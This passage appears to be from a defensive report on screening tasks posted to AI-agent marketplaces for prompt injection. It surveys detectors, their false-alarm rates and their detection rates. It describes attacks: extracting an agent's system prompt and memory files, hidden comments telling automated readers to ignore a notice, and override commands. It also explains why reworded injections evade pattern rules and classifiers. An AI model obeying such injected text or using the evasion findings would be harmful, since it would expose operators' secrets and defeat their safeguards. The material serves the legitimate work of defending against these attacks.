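The same reasoning applies to a screen that passes or blocks a task. If a task requires an extra software package, agents whose operators allow the installation and agents whose operators forbid it may be reading the task on a marketplace at the same time, so either decision would be wrong for some of those operators.

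The theorem is correct, but it does not justify an unqualified "always", because it applies only where two such situations exist. The researchers acknowledge that it does not prove they exist in every deployment. To extend the result to every possible set of checks, they have to assume that each set leaves at least one such pair. They argue for this informally, on the grounds that attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. The assumption seems plausible for an assistant that handles any email anyone sends, but it is much less obvious for an agent with a narrow job and two or three tools. The theorem also does not show how common the ambiguous cases are.

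Extra evidence can remove the ambiguity. The researchers mention cryptographic proof of who sent a message, checks against outside records and asking the user. The word "may" in their paper's title reflects some of this caution.

If a poster pretends to be the marketplace's security team, the marketplace knows that it did not write the message. A statement that the agent already has permission, which was the hardest clause to judge in the email experiment, would also usually be suspicious in a public task. The sender of an email knows whose assistant will read it, so the statement could be true. Someone who posts a public task generally does not know which agents will read it, and so has little basis for saying what their operators have approved. There are exceptions, such as a company that posts work for its own agents.

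### Requests that a marketplace can bar for everyone

The best reply to the context argument is that a marketplace can make its own rules, so it does not always need to know what each operator allows. The theorem assumes a standard of what is appropriate but does not specify where that standard comes from. If a marketplace forbids posters from asking for an agent's passwords, any such request is improper there, even if the operator would have agreed to it. Since no such request is legitimate, the screen cannot mistake a legitimate one for an attack.

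Requests for credentials, such as passwords, access keys and the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, are the clearest candidate for screening by text alone, because hardly any honest job requires a worker to hand over its own. Requests for an agent's startup instructions are another, because those instructions can reveal much more than the operator's preferences. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on the developer Lucas Valbuena's test of OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. He found that outsiders could extract an agent's system prompt, tool settings and memory files. With Gemini 3 Pro as the model, the first attempt extracted the full system prompt.

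*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) describes a February 2026 challenge that invited strangers to trick an OpenClaw agent into revealing a secret file. The agent received about 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, change its own configuration files because of an email, or run commands that arrived by email. A marketplace could adopt the first two rules for everyone with little loss, but the third would make much programming work impossible because a poster often has to tell a worker which commands to run.

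Even a ban on requests for credentials needs careful wording. A job to repair a login page will mention passwords, and the poster may supply a test account. Someone may hire an agent to write startup instructions for a new chatbot. The ban should cover only the worker's own secrets, so the screen has to determine whose secrets the poster is asking for. This is usually clear from the task text, but not from a search for the word "password".

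The OpenAgents bounties, in which several agents published their startup instructions, are a good test of this approach. A marketplace with such a ban could have rejected at least eleven of the project's issues without knowing anything about the operators or the maintainers' motives. If the project really was an academic study, its organisers could have asked operators directly for consent. That would have been a small inconvenience compared with the position of the operator who had to ask for sensitive data to be deleted.

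The ban would not have covered all the information requested in the issues, which also included details of the worker's computer. Bug reports normally include the operating system. A home directory is more sensitive because its name often contains the user's name, but a programmer may still need to mention one when explaining an error. According to *bounty hunting agent ecosystem 2*, the blog post that documented the case, the operator who asked for deletion had apparently exposed a wallet address as well. On a marketplace that pays in cryptocurrency, the poster needs the worker's wallet address to pay them. Whether these requests are acceptable depends on the job and the operator, so the marketplace still can't judge them from the task text alone.

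The project's hidden comments are easier to judge. They were instructions for automated readers to disregard a visible notice that the bounties paid nothing, and it is hard to think of an operator who would want an agent to follow them. *The Devil is in the Context* defines hidden text relative to a particular view of a document. A marketplace controls the view its moderators use, so it can compare what the page displays with what agents receive. In this case, however, the comments were in the project's contributor guide, so a screen that checked only the issues would have missed them.

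A marketplace can ban the request however it is worded, but its screen still has to recognise each wording. The OpenAgents issues described the startup instructions in at least seven ways, including as configuration, a payload and session context.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the marketplace has decided exactly what it forbids. It still has to find the offending tasks, and how useful its flags are depends on how rare those tasks are. Let π be the share of tasks that are malicious, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Precision, the share of flagged tasks that are malicious, is then:

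precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all tasks that are malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all tasks that are harmless and flagged.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 10,000 tasks are malicious, and a screen catches 45 of them (90%) and misses five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless tasks, it produces about 100 false alarms, and its precision, the share of flagged tasks that are malicious, is about 31%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, there are only about ten false alarms and precision rises to about 82%.

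The table adds a case in which attacks are five times rarer.

| Malicious tasks in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | About 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Detecting more attacks would hardly improve precision. If 50 of 10,000 tasks are malicious and the false-positive rate is 1%, a screen that catches every attack still has a precision of only 33%. To reach 90% precision while catching 45 of the 50, the screen would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or five false alarms in 9,950 harmless tasks.

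The true share of attacks is rarely known, so it is better to calculate precision for a range of plausible shares than for a single guess. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends this and also suggests checking mainly at high-value decision points, where attacks make up more of the traffic. A marketplace might therefore look hardest at tasks that involve payments or access to accounts. But the honest tasks in that group may also look more like attacks, which would raise the false-positive rate and cancel some of the gain.

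*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how the rarity of attacks affects detectors that look for signs of an attack in records of an agent's tool calls. A marketplace screen works on different material, but the same formula for precision applies. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are. The precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

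Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. A marketplace would be badly misled if it used a precision figure from such a test set as a forecast.

### How low the false-positive rate must be

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), which favours restricting what agents can do with untrusted text, says that detectors need an "extremely low false positive rate" and that many existing ones do not perform well enough. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector built earlier by several of the same researchers, explains that the rate must be low because harmless traffic often greatly outweighs injections, which it calls the base rate problem. One use it considers is a model provider checking every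 request, including huge numbers of ordinary chats that contain almost no injections. At that scale, even a tiny false positive rate means refusing many innocent users.

*PromptShield* also shows that detectors miss more attacks when they are set to raise few false alarms. At thresholds that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts, the paper's own detector caught 65.3% of injections, and the original Prompt Guard, the best of the earlier detectors, caught 9.4%. In the 10,000-task illustration, the paper's detector would catch about 33 of the 50 malicious tasks, with a precision of 77%. Prompt Guard would catch about five, with a precision of 32%. The earlier figure of 82% therefore generously assumes that a screen can cut its false alarms tenfold and still catch 90% of attacks.

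The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens to a flagged task. If 50 of 10,000 tasks are malicious, a screen that catches 45 of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 145 tasks. A moderator who needs two minutes for each would spend about five hours reviewing them, which a marketplace might reasonably accept to stop 45 attacks. If the screen blocks tasks automatically, about 100 honest posters lose their postings, and many of them will not know why. The demand for an extremely low rate is most convincing for automatic blocking and for very large platforms.

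A marketplace would also struggle to confirm that its screen had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, includes one test set of 339 harmless tool outputs, where a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.3%. By a standard rule of thumb, a screen has to pass about 3,000 harmless texts without a false alarm before its operators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The marketplace also has to choose its threshold in advance. The re-evaluation set its thresholds on the same harmless texts it used for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

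False alarms also accumulate within a single task. A marketplace that screens the description, comments, edits and attachments may check ten pieces of text for one job. If each check has a 0.1% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 1% of legitimate tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

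## Tests of pattern rules and trained classifiers

Pattern rules and small trained classifiers are the cheapest screens a marketplace can run. In 2026 tests, rules flagged very little ordinary text but missed most attacks that lacked familiar wording. Some classifiers caught more attacks, but a widely used one also flagged 43% of harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. Results differed so much between test sets that a published detection rate does not reliably predict how well a screen will work on a marketplace's own tasks.

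### How pattern rules work

A pattern rule looks for wording that its author knows from earlier attacks. Programmers usually write these rules as regular expressions, a notation that lets one rule match many variants of a phrase, such as those with extra spaces or an added word.

The screen first normalises the text by putting it in lower case, replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets with the usual ones and removing invisible, zero-width characters. Otherwise a rule could miss a phrase that looks ordinary to a moderator. The software should also record what it removed, since hidden characters can be a warning sign. They are a weak sign on their own, because Persian spelling and many emoji need zero-width characters.

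Next, the screen compares the normalised text with its list of patterns. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for injection detectors, includes a rule screen with four groups of patterns: commands to override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, requests to adopt a persona, and signs of encoded text. The screen flags a text if any pattern matches. This is good enough for an experimental baseline, but on a marketplace it would treat a passing mention of system prompts the same as a demand for the agent's own prompt.

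Practical tools therefore give each rule a severity or confidence level and combine the results into one score. The open-source tool prompt-shield (not Jacob and colleagues' PromptShield detector) takes the highest confidence among the matching rules and adds a bonus for further matches. Its developer, Munirathinam, points out in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that this method ignores how reliable each rule has been and counts related matches twice. In a job to document sample prompts, one quoted prompt could trigger three similar rules and get a high score from a single piece of evidence.

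Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, timed a rule-based screen at tens of microseconds per text and trained classifiers at about 200 milliseconds. That difference matters for a service that checks every message in a busy chat system, but hardly matters for a marketplace, which could put 10,000 tasks through a trained classifier in about 33 minutes. A better reason than speed to use rules is that a moderator can see exactly which phrase matched and explain it to the poster.

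### What prompt-shield's rules caught

Munirathinam published the prompt-shield tests in April 2026 and revised them in July. The tests started with 26 rule-based detectors, which caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant, but only one of 60 in a collection from the company deepset. According to Munirathinam, this is because the contest entries mostly used stock commands, while the deepset attacks were mostly paraphrases.

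Even the 978 detections don't show that the rules catch successful attacks. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.8% of entries in the contest's first phase, which supplied the 1,000 attacks, fully succeeded against the assistant. If the sample was typical, it contained about eight successful attacks, and all eight could be among the 22 entries the rules missed.

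Munirathinam proposed seven additional techniques borrowed from other fields and tested three. The one that helped most comes from biology, where researchers line up two DNA or protein sequences to find stretches that match despite mutations. The version in prompt-shield lines up a text with 187 known attack phrases. An identical word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and a mismatch or an extra word subtracts 1.

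Suppose one of the listed phrases is "reveal the instructions" and an honest poster writes "show me the instructions". The synonym adds 2, the extra word subtracts 1 and the two identical words add 6, for a total of 7 out of a possible 9. If the software divides by the maximum, the result is 0.78, which is above the detector's threshold of 0.6. The technique can catch reworded attacks, but it can also flag ordinary requests.

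The table shows what the alignment technique added. NotInject contains only harmless sentences with attack-like words. Munirathinam generated the synthetic documents for these tests.

| Test set | Attacks caught by rules alone | Attacks caught with alignment | False alarms from rules alone | False alarms with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | No harmless texts | No harmless texts |
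| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| NotInject | No attacks | No attacks | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On deepset, the technique raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

That is a large improvement, but the screen still missed 46 of the 60 attacks. On AgentDojo, which is closer to marketplace work, alignment caught one more attack and raised three more false alarms.

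It made no difference on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless jobs for agents. The rules alone wrongly flagged 56 of the 176 harmless jobs, or 32%. Munirathinam says the rules react to combinations of action verbs and administrative terms, which legitimate requests also contain. This should worry a marketplace more than the NotInject result, because the marketplace's honest postings are also jobs for agents.

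Another added technique looks for sudden changes in writing style, on the theory that an injection brings a second author into a document. It compares features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters between neighbouring passages. It raised F1 from 0.889 to 1 on the synthetic documents. It did not change the scores on the five public sets, where most texts were too short for it.

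Munirathinam then tested the style detector on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained an injection. It missed all 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. Munirathinam had tuned it on injections written largely in capitals, but the new ones matched the tone of the surrounding text. The earlier perfect score therefore depended on the style of the first set of injections.

The rules and the alignment technique did better on the same documents, and the combined screen caught 22 of the 30 attacks. It caught all 18 that tried to steal data, change the agent's role or misuse its tools, but only one of the six requests for the system prompt. Six is a small sample, but the result matters because the OpenAgents bounties contained the same kind of request.

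With the third technique, prompt-shield lowers its threshold for any source that keeps sending texts that score just below it. In a test with a normal threshold of 0.7, ten texts from one source passed with scores of 0.65, and the tool then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. A text with the same score from another source still passed. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would catch a real attacker. It could suit marketplaces, because they know which account posted each task.

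### How much depends on the list

Munirathinam also ran the original rules on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught 63% of the attacks overall. On average, they caught about 92% of explicit override commands, 99% of attempts to steal data and 37% of subtler injections that read like normal requests. Munirathinam describes the 37% result as a structural ceiling on this kind of screening.

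The evidence for a ceiling on detection rates is thin because the rates for individual kinds of subtle injection, which ranged from 12% to 75%, all came from one developer's rules. Karunanidhi tested a much simpler set of regular expressions on 250 attacks from InjecAgent, one of the same three benchmarks, and it caught none, whereas prompt-shield's rules had caught 85% of the full InjecAgent set. Pattern rules are probably weak at detecting subtle requests, but the exact detection rate depends heavily on who wrote the rules and for what purpose.

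Rules written for other purposes can sometimes catch injections. Karunanidhi's own product, a memory store for agents called Aegis, includes patterns that stop it from saving passwords, access keys and payment-card numbers. These patterns caught 155 of the 250 InjecAgent attacks, because the attacks contained strings that looked like credentials. The product's injection rules caught none of them. A marketplace could use the same patterns to find secrets in a posting, but a polite request for the worker's password may contain no such string.

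### How a trained classifier works

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Developers usually start with a small language model, such as DeBERTa, that has already learned general English. During training, the model gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the score and the label. After many examples, the model tends to give attacks high scores and harmless texts low ones.

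The developer then chooses a threshold, τ, and the screen applies a simple test:

flag the text if its score ≥ τ

Shire and Kim trained on 27,093 texts, used another 3,989 to choose the threshold and kept 3,918 for the final test. They trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random starting conditions. All five versions performed almost equally well on the final test, but their best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. A score of 0.5 from such a model does not mean a 50% chance of an attack, and a threshold that suits one version may work badly for another.

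Shire and Kim chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on a set where about half the texts were attacks. A higher threshold would normally suit a marketplace, where attacks are much rarer.

Long descriptions are also a practical problem because their DeBERTa model can process at most 512 tokens at a time. The longest descriptions that OpenTask allows are roughly 5,000 tokens of English, so the software would have to split them into about ten pieces and score each one.

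### Prompt Guard 2 in use

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is tiny compared with current language models. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it in *RAISED* for comparison with their own defence, which trains agents to resist injections.

Their agents worked on simulated tasks with tools such as email and banking. Prompt Guard 2 scored all new text from a tool before the agent received it. Text with a safety score of at least 0.5 passed unchanged. Otherwise, the software replaced the entire text with a short notice that it had omitted the data because it detected an injection.

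The table gives the results without and with Prompt Guard 2 for two open models, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron.

| Agent and test | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |
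| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

With Gemma on AgentDojo, attack success fell by more than half, but the agent also became about a third less likely to finish its real job, probably because the notice replaced everything in a flagged text, including legitimate information the agent needed. Without an attack, the completion rate barely changed, so Prompt Guard 2 seems to have raised few damaging false alarms on these tasks.

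A marketplace can remove an entirely malicious task without harming an honest poster. But if a stranger leaves a malicious comment under an honest task, removing the whole task harms the person who posted it. Scoring the description and each comment separately lets the marketplace remove the comment and keep the task.

Dhouib and colleagues also used InjecAgent, which has a basic version of each attack and an enhanced version with an explicit override command. For Nemotron, Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the basic attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%. The classifier apparently detected the command rather than the improper request, so it may miss task injections, which need no such command. It had also failed to identify false claims of permission in the paired-email experiment.

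Other tests also found few false alarms and many misses. Karunanidhi found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,500 ordinary harmless texts, but caught only 22.8% of the deepset attacks and none of the 250 from InjecAgent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 37.3% for indirect injections. If those rates held on a marketplace with 50 malicious tasks in 10,000, the screen would catch about 19 of them and raise about 40 false alarms. Moderators could easily review that many flags, but about 31 malicious tasks would still get through.

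### Over-defence and NotInject

The standard test for over-defence is *NotInject*, which *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced. The researchers picked out words that were much more frequent in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary requests. They removed words that had little to do with attacks, then had a language model write harmless sentences using the rest. For example, a sentence might ask whether a cook can safely ignore the resting time in a recipe.

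The test has 339 sentences, divided equally into sets with one, two and three trigger words. Since all of them are harmless, every flag is a false alarm. A screen that flags nothing gets a perfect score, so the score means little without a detection rate. Karunanidhi reported both in August 2026.

| Screen | False alarms on NotInject | deepset attacks caught | InjecAgent attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
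| Simple regular expressions | 1.5% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Aegis, rules only | 1.5% | 14.4% | 62.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 6.5% | 22.8% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 42.8% | 41.4% | 66.0% |
| LLM Guard | 42.8% | 41.4% | 65.6% |

ProtectAI's classifier flagged a slightly larger share of the harmless NotInject sentences than of the real attacks in the deepset collection. LLM Guard's results are so close to ProtectAI's that the two should probably count as one piece of evidence. ProtectAI's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless texts was about 4%, which would produce nearly 400 false alarms in 9,950 honest tasks.

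The number of trigger words also matters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety models, which screen mainly for harmful content. IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the sentences with one and 3.5% of those with three. These counts are small (10.6% is 12 sentences out of 113), but the increase is plausible, and a long task can contain many more than three such words. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, raised no false alarms.

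### Why jobs about security and prompts get flagged

In most training collections, phrases such as "system prompt" appear far more often in attacks than in harmless text. A classifier can therefore score well by treating these phrases as evidence of an attack, but it then wrongly flags legitimate jobs, such as writing a chatbot's system prompt, testing a login page or preparing a course on prompt injection.

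Shire and Kim measured false positives with 1,472 harmless texts about security, prompt injection and the design of system prompts. They wrote 600 themselves and took 872 from public collections. Their DeBERTa classifier had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test, yet it wrongly flagged about a third of the texts from public collections.

Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for three kinds of classifier, and no setting gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public texts. Even at the most favourable setting, DeBERTa flagged about 23% of those texts on average.

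They then added harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms almost disappeared on the 600 texts that Shire and Kim wrote, but remained common on the public ones. The classifier had apparently learned the style of the added examples without learning what makes a text harmless. Nobody has yet tested whether adding examples that closely match the public texts would fix this.

Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult and warn against using the results as everyday false-positive rates. For a general chatbot, the everyday rate should be much lower. It could be higher for a marketplace for AI agents, where much of the legitimate work may well be programming, security testing and prompt writing.

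### Why scores fall on unfamiliar text

Researchers often train a classifier on a random selection of their examples and test it on the rest, so the test texts closely resemble the training texts. This can overstate how well the classifier detects unfamiliar attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy with a random split, partly because the test texts came from the same templates as the training texts. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training and tested mostly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

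Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, ran a similar test on 18 whole collections of text with about 105,000 examples. Fomin trained a detector on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. For a detector based on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual kind of test to 0.912 in this one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

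The effect on harmless text can be much larger than the average effect. The Llama-based detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The figures come from different samples, so the comparison is approximate, but a marketplace would notice a difference of that size.

Fomin proposes that the drop occurs because a detector can learn which collection a text came from. Eleven of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the source was enough to classify their texts correctly. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that detectors could use this shortcut, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on the source, AUROC changed by only 0.1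 percentage points. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

These detectors use a language model's internal activity, so their exact figures do not apply to classifiers that work directly on text. But those classifiers have the same general problem. ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier caught 66% of the InjecAgent attacks in Karunanidhi's test but only 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's collections. Deepset's DeBERTa classifier caught 99.8% of Fomin's attacks but also wrongly flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

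Accuracy can also vary with subject matter. In Shire and Kim's tests, a small classifier called DistilBERT detected nearly all attacks in texts on most subjects but only 43.5% of those in texts about code. A simpler classifier based on word counts wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts. A marketplace that lists both programming jobs and work on legal contracts could encounter both problems. None of these studies used real marketplace postings.

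### What fixed test sets are good for

A fixed test set is still useful for comparing screens because every screen gets the same texts. It can show, for example, that a classifier catches override commands but misses improper requests. A marketplace can rerun the set after each update to a screen to check that the new version still catches what the old one did.

The choice of harmless texts matters as much as the choice of attacks. If a test set contains only attacks and everyday chat, a screen can do well by recognising attack vocabulary alone. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) avoids this by mixing attacks with NotInject sentences, which are harmless but deliberately resemble attacks. It also uses a separate test without such look-alikes. A large gap between a screen's results on the two tests would suggest that it relies heavily on vocabulary.

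The attacks in a fixed test set also don't adapt to the detector. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that tests against attackers who adapt remain rare.

The most relevant test for a marketplace is on its own postings. It can run a new screen without acting on the flags, and have moderators check the flagged tasks and a sample of those that passed. Munirathinam plans a similar trial for a change to prompt-shield's scoring, in which the old and new versions would run side by side for several weeks but only the old one would block anything.

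## Tests of language models as screeners and of text filters

A general language model can screen tasks without special training and can catch injections that contain no familiar attack phrases. Its weakness is that it also flags honest text. In an October 2026 test on web pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but flagged 15% of clean pages. Filters that delete injected text work well in simulated offices, but the most accurate one needs the user's instructions, which a marketplace doesn't have.

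### AgentDojo

Many of the results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in mid-2024. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email and a calendar. It has 97 jobs for an agent, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Each test pairs one of these jobs with an attacker's goal, such as stealing private data, and plants the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing the job. Software then compares the final state of the simulated accounts with the expected state to determine whether the agent did its job and whether it also did what the attacker wanted.

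### PromptArmor

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, used an ordinary language model as the screen. The software sends the model a piece of text and asks whether it contains a prompt injection. If the model answers yes, it also copies out the injected part. Models don't always copy exactly, so the software allows for small differences in spacing and punctuation when it looks for that part in the original. It then deletes the part and passes the remaining text to the agent.

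The researchers tested four screening models on 629 AgentDojo combinations, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They used four standard wordings of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

| Screening model | Harmless texts flagged | Injections missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
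| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

When GPT-4.1 screened the text, the agent completed 72% of its assigned jobs under attack, up from 64%, because it could continue with the cleaned text.

Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded more than half the time when it worked as an agent without protection, but the same model was very accurate when it only screened for attacks, missing almost none. A marketplace can therefore screen tasks with a model that doesn't resist every injection as an agent.

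A language model must be large enough to screen for injections. Among Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, the version with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 63% of harmless texts. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version had rates close to zero for both errors. GPT-3.5 had a different problem because it could not interpret the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition to its prompt cut its misses from 60% to 16%, but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11%.

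A marketplace could run PromptArmor before any agent reads a task. It needs only a model and the text, although Shi and colleagues say the user's request can help when the text alone looks harmless.

Deleting text is riskier on a marketplace than in an inbox. If the screen removes an honest requirement, the worker may do the wrong job and not get paid. A marketplace can avoid this by using the model only to flag tasks, or by showing the poster the proposed deletions.

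### The honest instructions that AgentDojo lacks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why AgentDojo makes many defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 jobs require an agent to change its plan after reading something. In the bill-paying job, for example, the agent can plan from the start to read a file and send money. The data also rarely contain helpful instructions from third parties, so a screen can score well by treating every instruction in outside text as an attack. That rule would flag almost every task on a marketplace.

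The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 longer jobs in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to follow at least one instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Two trained classifiers, ProtectAI's and PIGuard, flagged these instructions as attacks so often that agents completed almost no jobs. Prompt Guard 2 let too many attacks through, as it did in other tests.

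AgentDyn is closer to marketplace work than AgentDojo is, but it is still easier in one respect, because its legitimate instructions are scattered through other material, while a task description is mostly instructions. PromptArmor's false-positive rate of under 1% on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence of how often it would flag legitimate tasks.

### Screeners that need more than the text

*Passing the Test You Trained On* tested two small general models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each piece of text from a tool, the model also received the user's request and had to answer whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no", so the threshold could be adjusted as with a classifier.

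At thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless texts, the two models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. The τ-bench injections were in product names, which an outside seller could write. The best trained classifier, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. So knowing the user's request did not make up for the lack of special training, at least in models this small.

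The question in the prompt may also have limited what the models could find, because it focused on unwanted actions. On a third benchmark, BIPIA, Qwen caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. The study tested only one wording, so it doesn't show how much a better question would narrow that gap. A marketplace that wants to catch requests for startup instructions should probably name them in its prompt.

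These screeners would not work on a marketplace in the form tested, because they need the operator's request, which the marketplace does not know. One version of the monitor described in *AgentWatcher* (2026) needs the agent's response as well as its task and the outside text. An operator can supply all three, but the response exists only after the agent has read the text, which is too late for screening.

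AgentWatcher's written rules would also flag some honest tasks. Under one rule for agents that use tools, a text is an injection if it explicitly calls attention to particular information. Honest posters often do this, for example to point out a file format or a deadline.

### DataFilter

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to return a text without its injected instructions. The model does the same job as PromptArmor, but in one step.

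The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B and about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection in which each example pairs an instruction with data to apply it to. To simulate an attack, they inserted one example's instruction and data into another example's data. The correct output was the second example's original data. They varied the wording of the attacks and put them at the beginning, the end and random points in between. They also included every example without an attack, so that the model learned to leave clean text unchanged.

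After removing an injection, early versions of the model sometimes continued the text with invented material or repeated themselves endlessly. The researchers fixed the invented continuations with training examples that stopped abruptly, and the repetition with a special token that marked the end of the data.

The next table compares DataFilter with the researchers' own reconstruction of PromptArmor, which used GPT-4.1 for screening. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

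| Test | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, most successful wording | 42.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent, basic version | 34.4% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent, with an explicit override command | 38.6% | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo jobs completed with no attack | 81.4% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

PromptArmor did worse in this test than in its original one, especially on InjecAgent. The original code was not available, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version and changed the prompt, which makes the comparison imperfect. The drop in completed jobs is still a useful warning. They found that PromptArmor sometimes removed harmless content, even on a benchmark with few honest instructions.

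The researchers estimated that DataFilter added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo job. It can also process structured data one field at a time and then reassemble the fields, which would suit a task with a separate title, description and list of criteria.

However, DataFilter needs a trusted instruction to compare the data with. It keeps what is relevant to that instruction and removes commands, requests and questions that are not. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the instruction, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but only because the filter deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction.

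That version would be useless on a marketplace. In OpenTask's sample documentation job, it would delete the request to write the documentation. The standard version would have no trusted instruction to compare the task with. The task's title can't serve as one, because the poster wrote that too.

An operator could run DataFilter but might not gain much from it either. If the agent's standing instruction is only to find paid work and do it, a harmful requirement can look as relevant as an honest one. DataFilter also performs poorly when the trusted instruction is very long, so the operator would have to supply a short version.

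### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection relies on injections diverting language models from their assigned tasks. The screening software gives a model a trivial task, such as repeating a short random string, and places the suspicious text after it. The text passes if the model repeats the string; otherwise, something in the text has probably interfered with the task.

The best-known version is *DataSentinel* (2025), which uses a random string of about seven characters. It trains the screening model to be unusually easy to distract, so that even a weak injection would make the model fail. The method needs only the text and a model, so a marketplace could run it without access to agents.

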